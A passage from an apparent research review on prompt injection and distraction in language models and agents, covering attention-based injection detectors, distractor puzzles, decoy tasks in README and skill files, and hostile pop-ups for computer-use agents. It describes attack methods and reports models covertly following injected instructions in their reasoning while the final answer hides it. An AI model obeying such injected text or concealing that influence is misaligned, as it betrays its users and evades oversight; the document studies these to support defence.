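Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at catching successful attacks on both models, but among the weakest on failed ones. In this experiment, diverted attention was a better sign of a successful attack than of the presence of an injection. PIShield showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model has to draw on an injected instruction to carry it out, and that this shows up in the attention weights.

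A single AUROC for all attacks would hide this difference, because it depends on the share of attacks that succeed. Attention Tracker's overall AUROC on Qwen was 0.794, with 40% of the attacks succeeding. If only 10% had succeeded, with the same scores for each group, it would have been about 0.72. A detector can therefore look worse on a model that resists more attacks, even if it detects the successful ones just as well.

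Differences between the attacks could account for some of the gap between successful and failed ones. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all made with the same recipe. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so Attention Tracker may have been responding partly to their shared wording. But they made up only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, where the gap was almost the same, at 0.26 compared with 0.25 on Gemma. The recipe therefore can't explain most of the gap, though the original attacks may also have differed in length, source and style.

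The pattern does not hold in every setting. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on four short text tasks with six models, and it detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. In the sentiment task, it also flagged every attack that Qwen3-8B resisted, which was 322 of 500 with the weakest version of the developer's instructions and all 500 with the two strongest. On short inputs with conventional injections, attention may move far enough to trigger the detector even when the model stays on task.

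Qin and colleagues also trained two probes on the share of attention that each head gave to the original instruction, one to detect injections and the other to predict whether an injection would work. In Qwen3-8B, the detection probe used about 10 heads per task, most of which attended less to the instruction during an injection. The prediction probe typically used 100 to 300 heads, most of them different from the detection probe's. In roughly half of the prediction probe's heads, more attention to the original instruction was associated with a successful attack, which a simple rule that distracted models neglect their instructions can't explain.

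### Why the two October studies differ

Kawasaki and Lee's AUROC of 0.57 on AgentDojo is compatible with Gupta and Tembey's 0.949 on successful attacks because the two figures measure different things. Gupta and Tembey's results for failed attacks, 0.691 and 0.636, are much closer to Kawasaki and Lee's. The AgentDojo score may be low because the models resisted most of the injections, but this is a guess, since Kawasaki and Lee did not separate their results by outcome.

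Separating outcomes is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Attention Tracker scored 0.97 on deepset without doing so. Length may also matter. AgentDojo's tool outputs are long and structured, while Gupta and Tembey used single prompts with a clearly marked boundary between task and content, and did not report how the results changed with length. Kawasaki and Lee also used older models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and with a sample of 51, chance could have had a large effect.

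A small analysis in *IterInject* (2026) suggests that separating successful attacks from failed ones would help on AgentDojo. Across 90 attacks on Qwen3.5-27B, successful injections received more attention than failed ones in a few heads. This doesn't show that Attention Tracker would have selected those heads. A better test would record whether each attack worked in long agent runs and compare those runs with harmless ones of the same length.

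### Does diverted attention make a model obey?

Neither October study changed the attention weights to see whether the model would behave differently, so neither shows that diverted attention causes the model to obey an injected command. The command can affect the reply only through attention heads, because they are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information from one token to another. It is less clear which heads carry the command, and whether the size of their weights shows that they do.

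A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the head multiplies the weight by the token's value. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a clear case of this mismatch. The experimenters edited a model's internal state, not its prompt, so that it wrote about the wrong topic. The model then gave extra attention to the word for the right topic, but it still wrote about the wrong one every time, even when they blocked that attention. In ordinary runs, blocking attention to the word always made the model lose the topic. The positions just before the reply made up only 6–8% of the attention to that word in ordinary runs, yet in one of the two models they accounted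 for most of its effect.

Research on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, supports the same conclusion. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), text wrapped around a harmful request drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether or not the model complied. Switching off selected attention heads completely still reduced compliance, while weakening them or shifting their attention had small and inconsistent effects. Heads can therefore affect compliance even when their attention shares look the same whether the model complies or not.

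Experiments on prompt injection give better causal evidence. Yu and colleagues took pairs of AgentDojo runs with the same workplace-chat task, one hijacked and one not, and swapped the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Inserting the state from a hijacked run caused 65.4% of the runs that had resisted to be hijacked. The reverse swap left only 15.2% of the hijacked runs still hijacked. By that layer, the last token had apparently received most of the information that determined the outcome. But the swap replaced the entire hidden state, so it doesn't identify which attention heads supplied that information.

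*IterInject* tested the role of attention more directly by blocking attention to the injected text. Among 28 successful attacks, blocking it in the mid-to-late layers reversed nine (32%), compared with four (14%) in the early layers and three (11%) in the last layers. Attention in the mid-to-late layers therefore carried some of the command's influence, but most of the attacks still worked without it. The differences between layers are based on only a few attacks.

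Changing attention throughout the model has a much larger effect. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each head a set of gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1. The gates multiply the head's weights on trusted text, untrusted text and markers by different amounts before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 3, a gate of 0.1 on the page and the injected token would raise the request's share from 0.24 to 0.76. The researchers trained only the gates, which total 46,080 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the share of users' tasks the model completed under attack rose from 36.2% to 52.4%.

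This is good evidence that attention can control whether a model follows an injection. It doesn't prove that the shift Attention Tracker measures is the usual cause, because training adjusted thousands of heads at once and the detector measures only a few. The gates also changed how gpt-oss-20b represented roles. Its hidden states identified tool outputs more accurately, and injected text looked less like a user's message. Attention and role confusion may therefore be at least partly the same process.

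Most of the gates reduced attention to untrusted text, but a minority increased it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads with these gates help the model detect injections. They tested this by asking gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. The unmodified model flagged 11.0% of them. It flagged 28.2% with only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, 3.6% with only the gates that reduced it, and 3.1% with all the gates on. The full defence therefore made the model less likely to warn its user about an attack. Every version followed the injection in fewer than 1% of cases.

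## Distracting text: irrelevant facts and embedded tasks

Most of the attention experiments used injected commands, but text that contains no command can also distract a model from the user's task. Irrelevant text still lowers the accuracy of many recent models, especially when it resembles the question. The evidence on embedded tasks, such as puzzles, is harder to interpret because the largest study attached a command to every task.

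### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem and gave it to an early OpenAI model, code-davinci-002. In the problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months. The task was to work out how much she would spend on soap in a year. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. The correct answer is $48 for six bars, but the model answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on how the researchers had asked it to set out its working.

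The $960 came from mixing the neighbour's ten months into Maria's soap purchases. The $96 is odder because it uses no number from the added sentence. The model multiplied $8 by 12, as if Maria bought a bar every month. Irrelevant text can therefore cause a reasoning error even when the model uses none of the numbers in it.

Shi and colleagues built 58,052 problems like this by adding irrelevant sentences to 100 originals, and tested a sample of 4,000. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the originals to 72.4% on the altered problems. It solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 originals. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Mentioning one of the problem's characters also lowered accuracy.

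Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could still solve nearly all of them, but less reliably.

Yang and colleagues later generated problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control the irrelevant material precisely. They found that this material affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic.

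### How newer models cope

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on 11 datasets, covering document search, reasoning, social bias and self-preservation, and tool use. They ran each question alone, then with a random document, with somebody else's chat history, and with a look-alike text that a language model had written to resemble the question. They removed any text that helped with the answer. Five of the models scored as follows:

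| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the last row. But each number in the table is a harmonic mean of 11 scores, which depends heavily on the lowest ones. One of this model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which alone accounts for most of the drop. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary average. This model's average falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average with look-alike text falls by 29%, compared with 38% by the harmonic mean.

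The effect varied widely by task. With look-alike text, Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On a simulated retail help desk, which requires tool use, it fell from 74.8 to 25.2. Some look-alikes may have acted more as misinformation than as irrelevant text, since text written to resemble a question can make a wrong answer seem plausible. Someone else's chat history is a cleaner test of irrelevance, and it cut the retail score to 40.0.

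Lee and colleagues also argue that random text can make a model misaligned. They cite Gemini's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, but in their table the 60.5 comes from look-alike text. The score was 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats.

In their agent experiment, giving the models tools such as a document retriever and a calculator improved results on clean questions. With distractors present, however, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs, and that errors from one step are fed back into the context and cause more errors in the next. They did not test these explanations separately.

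As distractors became more similar to the question, models reasoned for longer but still got more answers wrong. Longer distractors did not increase the amount of reasoning, so the models were probably checking whether the similar text mattered. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models also mentioned irrelevant details in images more often than the base models they came from.

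Other models can ignore a lot of irrelevant text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark from November, gave open-weight models a four-step chain of deductions and added irrelevant rules. Most models' accuracy stayed stable with 32 extra rules, and Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 still answered every problem correctly with 128. But DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64, so neither a larger model nor training in reasoning guaranteed resistance.

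gpt-oss-20b's perfect score and the losses of its larger sibling, gpt-oss-120b, are compatible because the tasks differ. A short chain of formal rules has a clear structure, and a model can follow it from one rule to the next. A customer's request surrounded by another customer's conversation gives it less to go on.

### Contextual entrainment

One possible cause of distraction is a model's tendency to repeat what it has just read. Llama-3.1-8B confidently gives the right answer when completing a sentence about which continent Greece is on, but putting the word "Asia" before the sentence makes "Asia" a much more likely completion. *Llama See, Llama Do* found the same effect with randomly chosen words, such as "Promotion", in all five models it tested. The probability of the repeated word often rose 10- to 100-fold. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

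Contextual entrainment makes errors more likely but doesn't necessarily cause them. The affected words usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so a hundredfold rise would bring even the most likely of them to only about 0.1, too little to displace a confident answer. In the test of capital cities, a distracting capital rose from an average rank of about 1,757 among possible next tokens to about 38, while the correct capital stayed first.

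The researchers traced the effect to a small set of attention heads. They trained a switch for each of the model's 1,024 heads to find the smallest set they could turn off to suppress the repeated word. For capital cities, they needed to turn off 36 heads. With those off, the distracting capital's average rank was about 1,290, and the model did nearly as well as before on other tasks. Different kinds of fact involved different sets of heads, ranging in size from 30 to 110.

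Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this work to whole sentences and 26 models. In one of their examples, the prompt states that Paris is part of France and then asks which country Tokyo is in. They measured how much likelier the model became to repeat the Paris sentence as its answer:

entrainment = mean log *P*(sentence | context, question) − mean log *P*(sentence | question)

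The mean is over the tokens in the sentence. Across six models, the average was 2.02, so each token became about *e*^2.02, or 7.5, times as likely. Liu and Chu then switched off several sets of heads and had the models answer freely:

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, unrelated fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
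| Heads shared by many kinds of fact (2–4% of all heads) | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads chosen for each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Switching off the shared heads halved entrainment and recovered 3.8 of the 16.8 percentage points of accuracy lost when the unrelated fact was added. Switching off heads chosen separately for each kind of fact removed almost all the entrainment but recovered only 1.4 points, partly because it also damaged the model's ability to answer the question when it appeared alone. Entrainment therefore seems to explain some of the lost accuracy, but these results don't establish how much.

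The averages include three base models, which lost far more than the three versions trained to follow instructions. In a related test, adding an unrelated fact lowered the base models' scores by between 12.9 and 49.4 points. Two of the instruction-trained versions lost between 6 and 7 points, and the third gained slightly. This difference matters for agents because they normally run on instruction-trained models.

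Liu and Chu report that as models get larger, entrainment falls and "distraction" rises. They define distraction as any change that the context makes to the probability of some other answer, including a good one. On opinion questions, Qwen3's entrainment fell from 3.91 in the smallest version to 3.35 in the largest, while the context's influence on related answers grew. Larger models may be better at picking up the topic, so this result doesn't show that they make more mistakes.

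### Does softmax make distraction unavoidable?

Softmax never gives a token an attention weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant text always takes some weight from relevant text. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call this "softmax crowding" and list it as one reason models use long contexts poorly. They argue that the score gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

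The reason is easy to derive. Suppose that one relevant token scores *m* higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens. Its weight is

*w* = exp(*m*) / (exp(*m*) + *n*)

and the gap it needs to keep that weight is

*m* = ln *n* + ln(*w* / (1 − *w*))

To get 90% of the weight, the relevant token needs a gap of 6.8 against 100 irrelevant tokens, 11.4 against 10,000 and 16.0 against a million. If a head could never produce a gap above 10, the relevant token would get less than half the weight once there were more than about 22,000 irrelevant tokens.

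Some dilution is therefore unavoidable, and very long contexts could make it serious, but the model may still answer correctly. Ten thousand times as much clutter requires a gap only about 2.4 times as large, which a model may be able to learn. Irrelevant tokens may also have small values and so contribute little to the result. A small change in probabilities rarely changes which answer comes first, as the capital-city test and the perfect scores with 128 irrelevant rules show.

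Crowding also poorly explains the failures researchers have measured. Adding a 20-token sentence to an 80-token problem raises the required gap by only about ln(100/80), or 0.22, even if nearly every token counts as irrelevant. Yet one such sentence was enough to change the answer for Maria's soap bill. The sentence's topic strongly affected results in that experiment, and similarity affected Lee and colleagues' models, but both enter the formula only through the scores. Models seem to fail mostly because they score the wrong text too highly, which training might improve.

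Crowding by irrelevant tokens also depends on the model's design. Mohsin and colleagues suggest sparse or hierarchical attention, in which a model does not spread its attention over every token at once.

### Embedded tasks

A puzzle, like the children's quiz on the museum page, gives the model another task. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such puzzles could distract a model from its original task. They used competition mathematics, programming problems, logic puzzles, bracket matching and simple arithmetic.

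They tested six models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), mathematics, following detailed instructions, calling tools, and judging which of two answers was better. They put the real task in the system message and the puzzle in the user's message, along with an instruction that conflicted with the real task. In the judging test, for example, someone who wanted a better grade could hide a mathematics problem in an answer and tell the judge to score that answer higher. For comparison, they tried ordinary injections with the conflicting instruction but no puzzle.

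The most and least resistant of the larger models had these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: clean | With puzzles | Instruction only | DeepSeek-R1: clean | With puzzles | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 99.0% | 84.9–89.9% | 88.9% | 89.2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Mathematics | 98.0% | 69.2–95.7% | 80.3% | 96.1% | 0–3.5% | under 1% |
| Following instructions | 93.1% | 85.2–91.4% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 8.1–44.5% | 47.7% |
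| Tool use | 55.3% | 52.5–53.7% | 53.4% | 49.8% | 9.2–44.2% | 46.2% |
| Judging answers | 85.0% | 79.9–83.4% | 84.5% | 70.5% | 0–1.2% | 2.6% |

The drop in accuracy also depended on where the puzzle appeared in the message, averaging 60.4% when the puzzle was at the end, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. The four smaller models, from the Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek families, mostly did badly too.

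Newer models have since replaced both of these models. The test was also harsher in one respect than an agent's usual situation, because an agent normally encounters a stranger's puzzle in a tool output, which should have less authority than the user's message.

### What did the damage

DeepSeek-R1 scored near zero in general knowledge because it obeyed the injected instruction to answer E, when the questions only have options A to D. If distraction had only reduced it to guessing, it would have scored about 25%. The instruction lowered the score just as much without any puzzle.

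This also offers a simpler explanation for one of the study's more surprising findings, that simple arithmetic was often as harmful as competition mathematics. Every puzzle came with a conflicting instruction, and a model that obeys it will fail however hard the puzzle is. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the finding to the presence of extra reasoning, whatever its difficulty.

The tool-use results are better evidence that puzzles do harm of their own. Tool use suffered least overall, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its structured system messages are harder to override. On this benchmark, the instruction alone barely lowered Qwen-3-8B's score, from 55.6% to 55.4%, but adding a puzzle lowered it to between 36.3% and 49.2%. Qwen-3-4B showed the same pattern, as did DeepSeek-R1 to a lesser extent.

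Some failures may have occurred simply because the model ran out of tokens. On the instruction-following test, an embedded programming puzzle raised DeepSeek-Llama-8B's average output from 2,110 tokens to 28,718, and its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 10.2%. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many runs probably ended before the model returned to the user's request.

On general-knowledge questions, Claude's accuracy fell by 9 to 14 percentage points, but a language model acting as judge labelled at most 6% of Claude's answers as distracted. With the instruction alone, accuracy fell by 10 points even though the judge labelled no answers as distracted. If the labels are right, obeying the embedded instruction can't explain much of the drop in accuracy.

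Zhang and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models easier to distract. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one with this training and one without, on mathematics and general knowledge. They write that the training improved accuracy on clean questions and worsened it with distractors, but in their table the trained version does slightly worse on clean questions and better with every type of distractor. The table's column labels are probably swapped, since switching them would make the table agree with both the text and its caption. Even if so, one pair of small models is weak evidence for a general claim about the method.

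### Covert compliance

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and many services show users only the answer. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort cases of distraction into three groups. In implicit compliance, the model starts on the puzzle without identifying any conflict. In overt compliance, it openly acknowledges the injected instruction. In covert compliance, the model follows the injection in its working, but the final answer gives no sign of it.

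| Model | Implicit | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 44% | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 57% | 13% | 30% |

These percentages are shares of distracted cases, and the number of such cases differed greatly between models. In general knowledge, the judge labelled at least 96% of DeepSeek-R1's answers as distracted for every kind of puzzle. A Claude user would therefore have encountered covert compliance in far fewer than 30% of answers.

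Zhang and colleagues describe the covert cases as concealment, which may overstate the models' initiative. One example injection in the paper includes an instruction not to mention it, so some of the models' silence could be due to following that instruction. Some tests also asked for little more than a letter or a pair of scores, which left no room to mention an injection. The risk to the user is the same either way, because someone who sees only an essay's grade can't tell that the essay's author influenced it. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could detect that influence.

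### Training models to stay on task

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this weakness through training. They added puzzles to ordinary requests, collected responses from three other reasoning models, and kept the responses that answered the real request correctly. They first trained each model to imitate about 5,100 good responses, then used 1,500 pairs to teach it to prefer a good response to a distracted one.

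With puzzles present, training raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from about 4.5% to 57.8%, averaged over three kinds of puzzle. Imitation alone raised it to 55.8%. Accuracy on questions without puzzles fell slightly, from 84.0% to 82.1%. On tool use with puzzles present, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 51.1%, close to the 53.4% the trained model scored without them.

Results for the other models were less even. Qwen-3-4B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning gained almost as much in general knowledge, but DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained only 9 points there and got slightly worse at judging. The paper reports that DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained 39.9 points in following instructions, from 16.7% to 56.6%, but it appears to have added the scores for the three kinds of puzzle (16.5%, 18.1% and 22.0%) instead of averaging them, which gives 18.9%.

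The test inserted the same kinds of puzzle that appeared in the training data, always in the middle of the message. A model could do well by learning what those insertions look like, so the study doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar side task. Yang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because training on strong distractors also helped their models with arithmetic problems unlike those in the training data.

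Imitation did much worse against text without commands. When Lee and colleagues used it on Qwen3-4B, the model's score with random documents fell from 35.7 to 21.2, apparently because it forgot some of what it already knew. They had more success with reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for picking out useful information while it reasoned. With look-alike text, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 24.6 to 33.4, but a larger Qwen model's only from 41.6 to 44.4. Learning to refuse an embedded instruction may be easier than learning to judge relevance, because what is relevant changes with every question.

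### Decoy tasks that only waste effort

An embedded task can do harm even if the user gets the right answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) placed harmless-looking problems in material that a model would read, so that it would work on them before answering its user. The attacker wants to raise the cost of running the model, and a wrong answer would draw attention to the attack. Later versions of the study added newer models and coding agents.

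GPT-5 normally used about 560 reasoning tokens on a question from FreshQA, a set of factual questions. Decoys raised this to between 3,600 and 15,500, or 6.4 to 27.7 times as many. Its accuracy was 86% without an attack and between 80% and 88% with one. On another set of questions, the increase was at most 46-fold. Images with irrelevant details had a smaller effect, at most 2.7-fold across three models.

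The study also helps separate the effect of a side task from that of a command to give a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1, which scored under 1% in Zhang and colleagues' general knowledge test, scored 78–86% here with decoys, compared with 90% without them. The decoys made it do up to 23 times as much reasoning. The comparison between the studies is rough, because this test had only 50 questions and the researchers designed the decoys to leave answers intact. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek-R1 did so badly in Zhang and colleagues' test mostly because it followed the command to answer wrongly.

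Kumar and colleagues tested three coding agents by putting decoys in README files, source code and skill files, which contain instructions for particular jobs. The agents wrote programs that the researchers checked with unit tests:

| Agent | Normal reasoning tokens | With decoys | Increase | Unit tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 186 | 729–795 | 3.9–4.3× | 100% |
| Claude Code | 225 | 253–622 | 1.1–2.8× | 100% |
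| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 7,269–9,175 | 10.1–12.7× | 100% |

When the decoy was in source code, Claude Code's reasoning tokens increased only 1.1-fold, but its output tokens, which the researchers counted separately, more than doubled. With skill files, its output tokens quadrupled. Counting only reasoning tokens would miss most of the extra work and make Claude Code look nearly immune to decoys in source code.

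More tokens generally mean a longer wait, though not necessarily in proportion. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 15,000 extra tokens would cost about $4 for a single question. Under a flat subscription, the company running the service would pay, and the user would see a correct answer after an unusually long wait.

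## Distraction on the screen: pop-ups, notices and decoy buttons

Many agents operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Pop-ups, notices and stray buttons can distract these agents from their task, much as a puzzle in a document can. Each wrong click also changes what the agent sees next.

### From a screenshot to a click

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a tour on the museum's website. The agent repeats four steps until it finishes or reaches a limit:

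1. The software captures the screen as a screenshot, an accessibility tree (the text outline of its elements) or both.
2. The software adds this to the context, along with the user's task and a record of earlier steps.
3. The model chooses an action, such as clicking "Book a tour", and gives the target's pixel coordinates or its number in the tree.
4. The software carries out the click and captures the screen again.

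An agent that works from screenshots alone has to estimate the coordinates from the image, a skill researchers call grounding. Other agents also receive the tree, often with matching numbers drawn on the screenshot, so they can pick an element by its number.

An agent is booking a museum visit when a box offering membership opens over the page. If the agent has poor perception, it may misjudge where the booking button is and click the box instead. An agent that sees both buttons clearly may still choose the wrong one, perhaps because membership seems relevant to a visit. Or the agent may lose track of its plan, follow the box to a membership form and start filling it in. All three failures can begin with the same click, so counting wrong clicks doesn't distinguish them.

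### Coupons and hostile pop-ups

In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied distraction without an attacker. They made 1,198 screenshots, each with a goal and something irrelevant to it: a pop-up box in an online shop (662), a made-up search result (250), a made-up product among the recommendations (176), or chat messages that suggested another action (110). Ten models each chose one action per screenshot, which the researchers labelled correct, distracted, or invalid if it matched nothing available on the screen. GPT-4o did best, with 74% of its actions correct and 9% distracted. The distracted share ranged from 7% to 28% across the ten models.

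To separate perception from choice, they also tried giving the models a written list of the actions available on the screen. These are some of the results for pop-up boxes:

| Model | Screenshot only: correct | Distracted | Invalid | With the list: correct | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
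| CogAgent | 52.7% | 30.6% | 16.7% | 43.4% | 53.3% | 3.3% |
| SeeClick | 6.6% | 2.2% | 91.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

SeeClick, a small model trained to operate interfaces, had mostly failed because it couldn't find anything valid to click, and the list fixed that. But the distracted share rose in nine of the ten models and quadrupled for GPT-4o. Better perception therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent stays on task, and can even help it find the wrong button.

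The test's design may explain part of the rise. An agent is more likely to pick the pop-up's button by chance from a short list, and the user's goal in these screenshots was only to browse the website, so accepting an offer didn't depart very clearly from it. The test also ended after one action, so it couldn't show whether an agent would have recovered.

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, made the pop-ups hostile. They used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that runs real desktop software, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of websites. Each pop-up showed a short version of the user's own request and an instruction to click, so it was a visible injected command as well as a distractor. They tested five models of the GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 generation:

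| Test | Steps on which the agent clicked the pop-up | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshot only | 80–100% | 6–22% | 0–6% |
| OSWorld, screenshot and tree | 89–95% | 6–58% | 2–10% |
| VisualWebArena, screenshot and tree | 62–78% | 49–64% | 43–49% |

The researchers put pop-ups on the screen whenever there was room, and clicking one only wasted a step. Many agents ran out of steps before finishing their tasks. Agents on VisualWebArena were affected less because they could finish more than half of the tasks within five steps. On a real site, a single click might have installed malware, so the drop in task completion understates the danger.

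### Does reading the accessibility tree help?

An accessibility tree lists a pop-up separately from the page beneath it, which might make the pop-up easier to ignore. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this format in *MIRAGE-Bench*, using adverts and update notices related to the user's task. They added each pop-up as text at the end of the tree, where real pop-ups usually appear, and asked 13 models for their next action. Another model judged the replies.

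The pop-ups misled the models in 0% to 15% of cases. Six models, including GPT-4o, were never misled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 15%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that text-based pop-ups distract agents less than visual ones, but they did not show the same pop-ups in screenshots. Their pop-ups also looked like ordinary adverts and lacked the hostile pop-ups' direct instruction to click.

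Zhang, Yu and Yang provide a closer comparison, because they ran GPT-4-Turbo on the same OSWorld tasks with and without the tree. They also varied the pop-up's heading, since a real attacker would rarely know the user's request:

| Pop-up's heading | Clicked, screenshot only | Clicked, screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|
| The user's actual request | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| A fake virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% |
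| A guess at the request, based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% |

The tree helped when the heading was a virus warning or a guess, but hardly at all when the heading matched the user's request. The tree could also strengthen the attack. The click rate for the matching heading fell from 91.8% to 68.1% when the researchers left the pop-up's text description in the tree blank.

An agent can have a low click rate because it failed to find the pop-up, not because it resisted. When the pop-up asked for a click without giving its own coordinates, the screenshot-only agent clicked it on 11.3% of steps, compared with 72.8% for the agent with the tree. The screenshot-only agent apparently couldn't work out where the pop-up was. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that their weaker models may similarly have overlooked text at the end of a long tree.

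### Decoy icons

A distractor on the screen doesn't need to contain words. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (April 2026), Yang, Jin and colleagues added harmless icons from real interfaces to 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. Each screenshot came with an instruction that called for a single click. The icons had to look different from the correct target and could not cover it.

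The researchers scored each model only on screenshots where it had clicked correctly without the icons. They compared deliberately chosen icons with random ones:

| Model | Missed the target, random icons | Missed the target, chosen icons |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | About 23% | 52% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | About 8% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | About 8% | 32% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | About 8% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 3% | 22% |

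These rates count a screenshot as a miss if any attempt made the model miss over five rounds of three attempts each, so they are not the chances of missing on a single attempt. After one round, the chosen icons had made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss on only 7% of screenshots.

A missed click could land anywhere, so Yang, Jin and colleagues also counted clicks on the added icons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked one on 15% of screenshots, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 24%. After UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed a target once, it clicked a chosen icon in 23% of later attempts on the same screenshot, but a random icon in less than 1%. The chosen icons were clearly attracting clicks. Random icons still led to some misses, perhaps because they made an already difficult screen harder to read.

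The models had one short instruction and no competing task, so these errors look more like misidentifying the target than losing track of the user's goal. It is unclear how many of the errors would have made a whole task fail, because the test ended with the click. An agent that opened the wrong menu might have noticed and gone back.

### Everyday disruptions

Whole tasks were the subject of Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, a May 2026 benchmark with no attacker. They took OSWorld's 369 tasks and disrupted each in nine ways, for 3,321 tasks in all. Some disruptions changed what the agent saw, others interfered while it worked, and two put a fault in the environment from the start. The nine models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of tasks that three of them completed, along with an improved agent that the researchers built:

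| Disruption | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 22.4% | 8.1% | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Stray marks | 23.3% | 20.4% | 6.6% | 27.3% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% | 19.3% | 6.3% | 26.5% |
| Overlapping applications | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2.8% | 21.2% |
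| Accidental clicks | 22.5% | 14.4% | 4.6% | 24.4% |
| Minimised application | 20.8% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| No network | 22.0% | 19.8% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| Login check | 10.5% | 9.4% | 7.8% | 20.2% |

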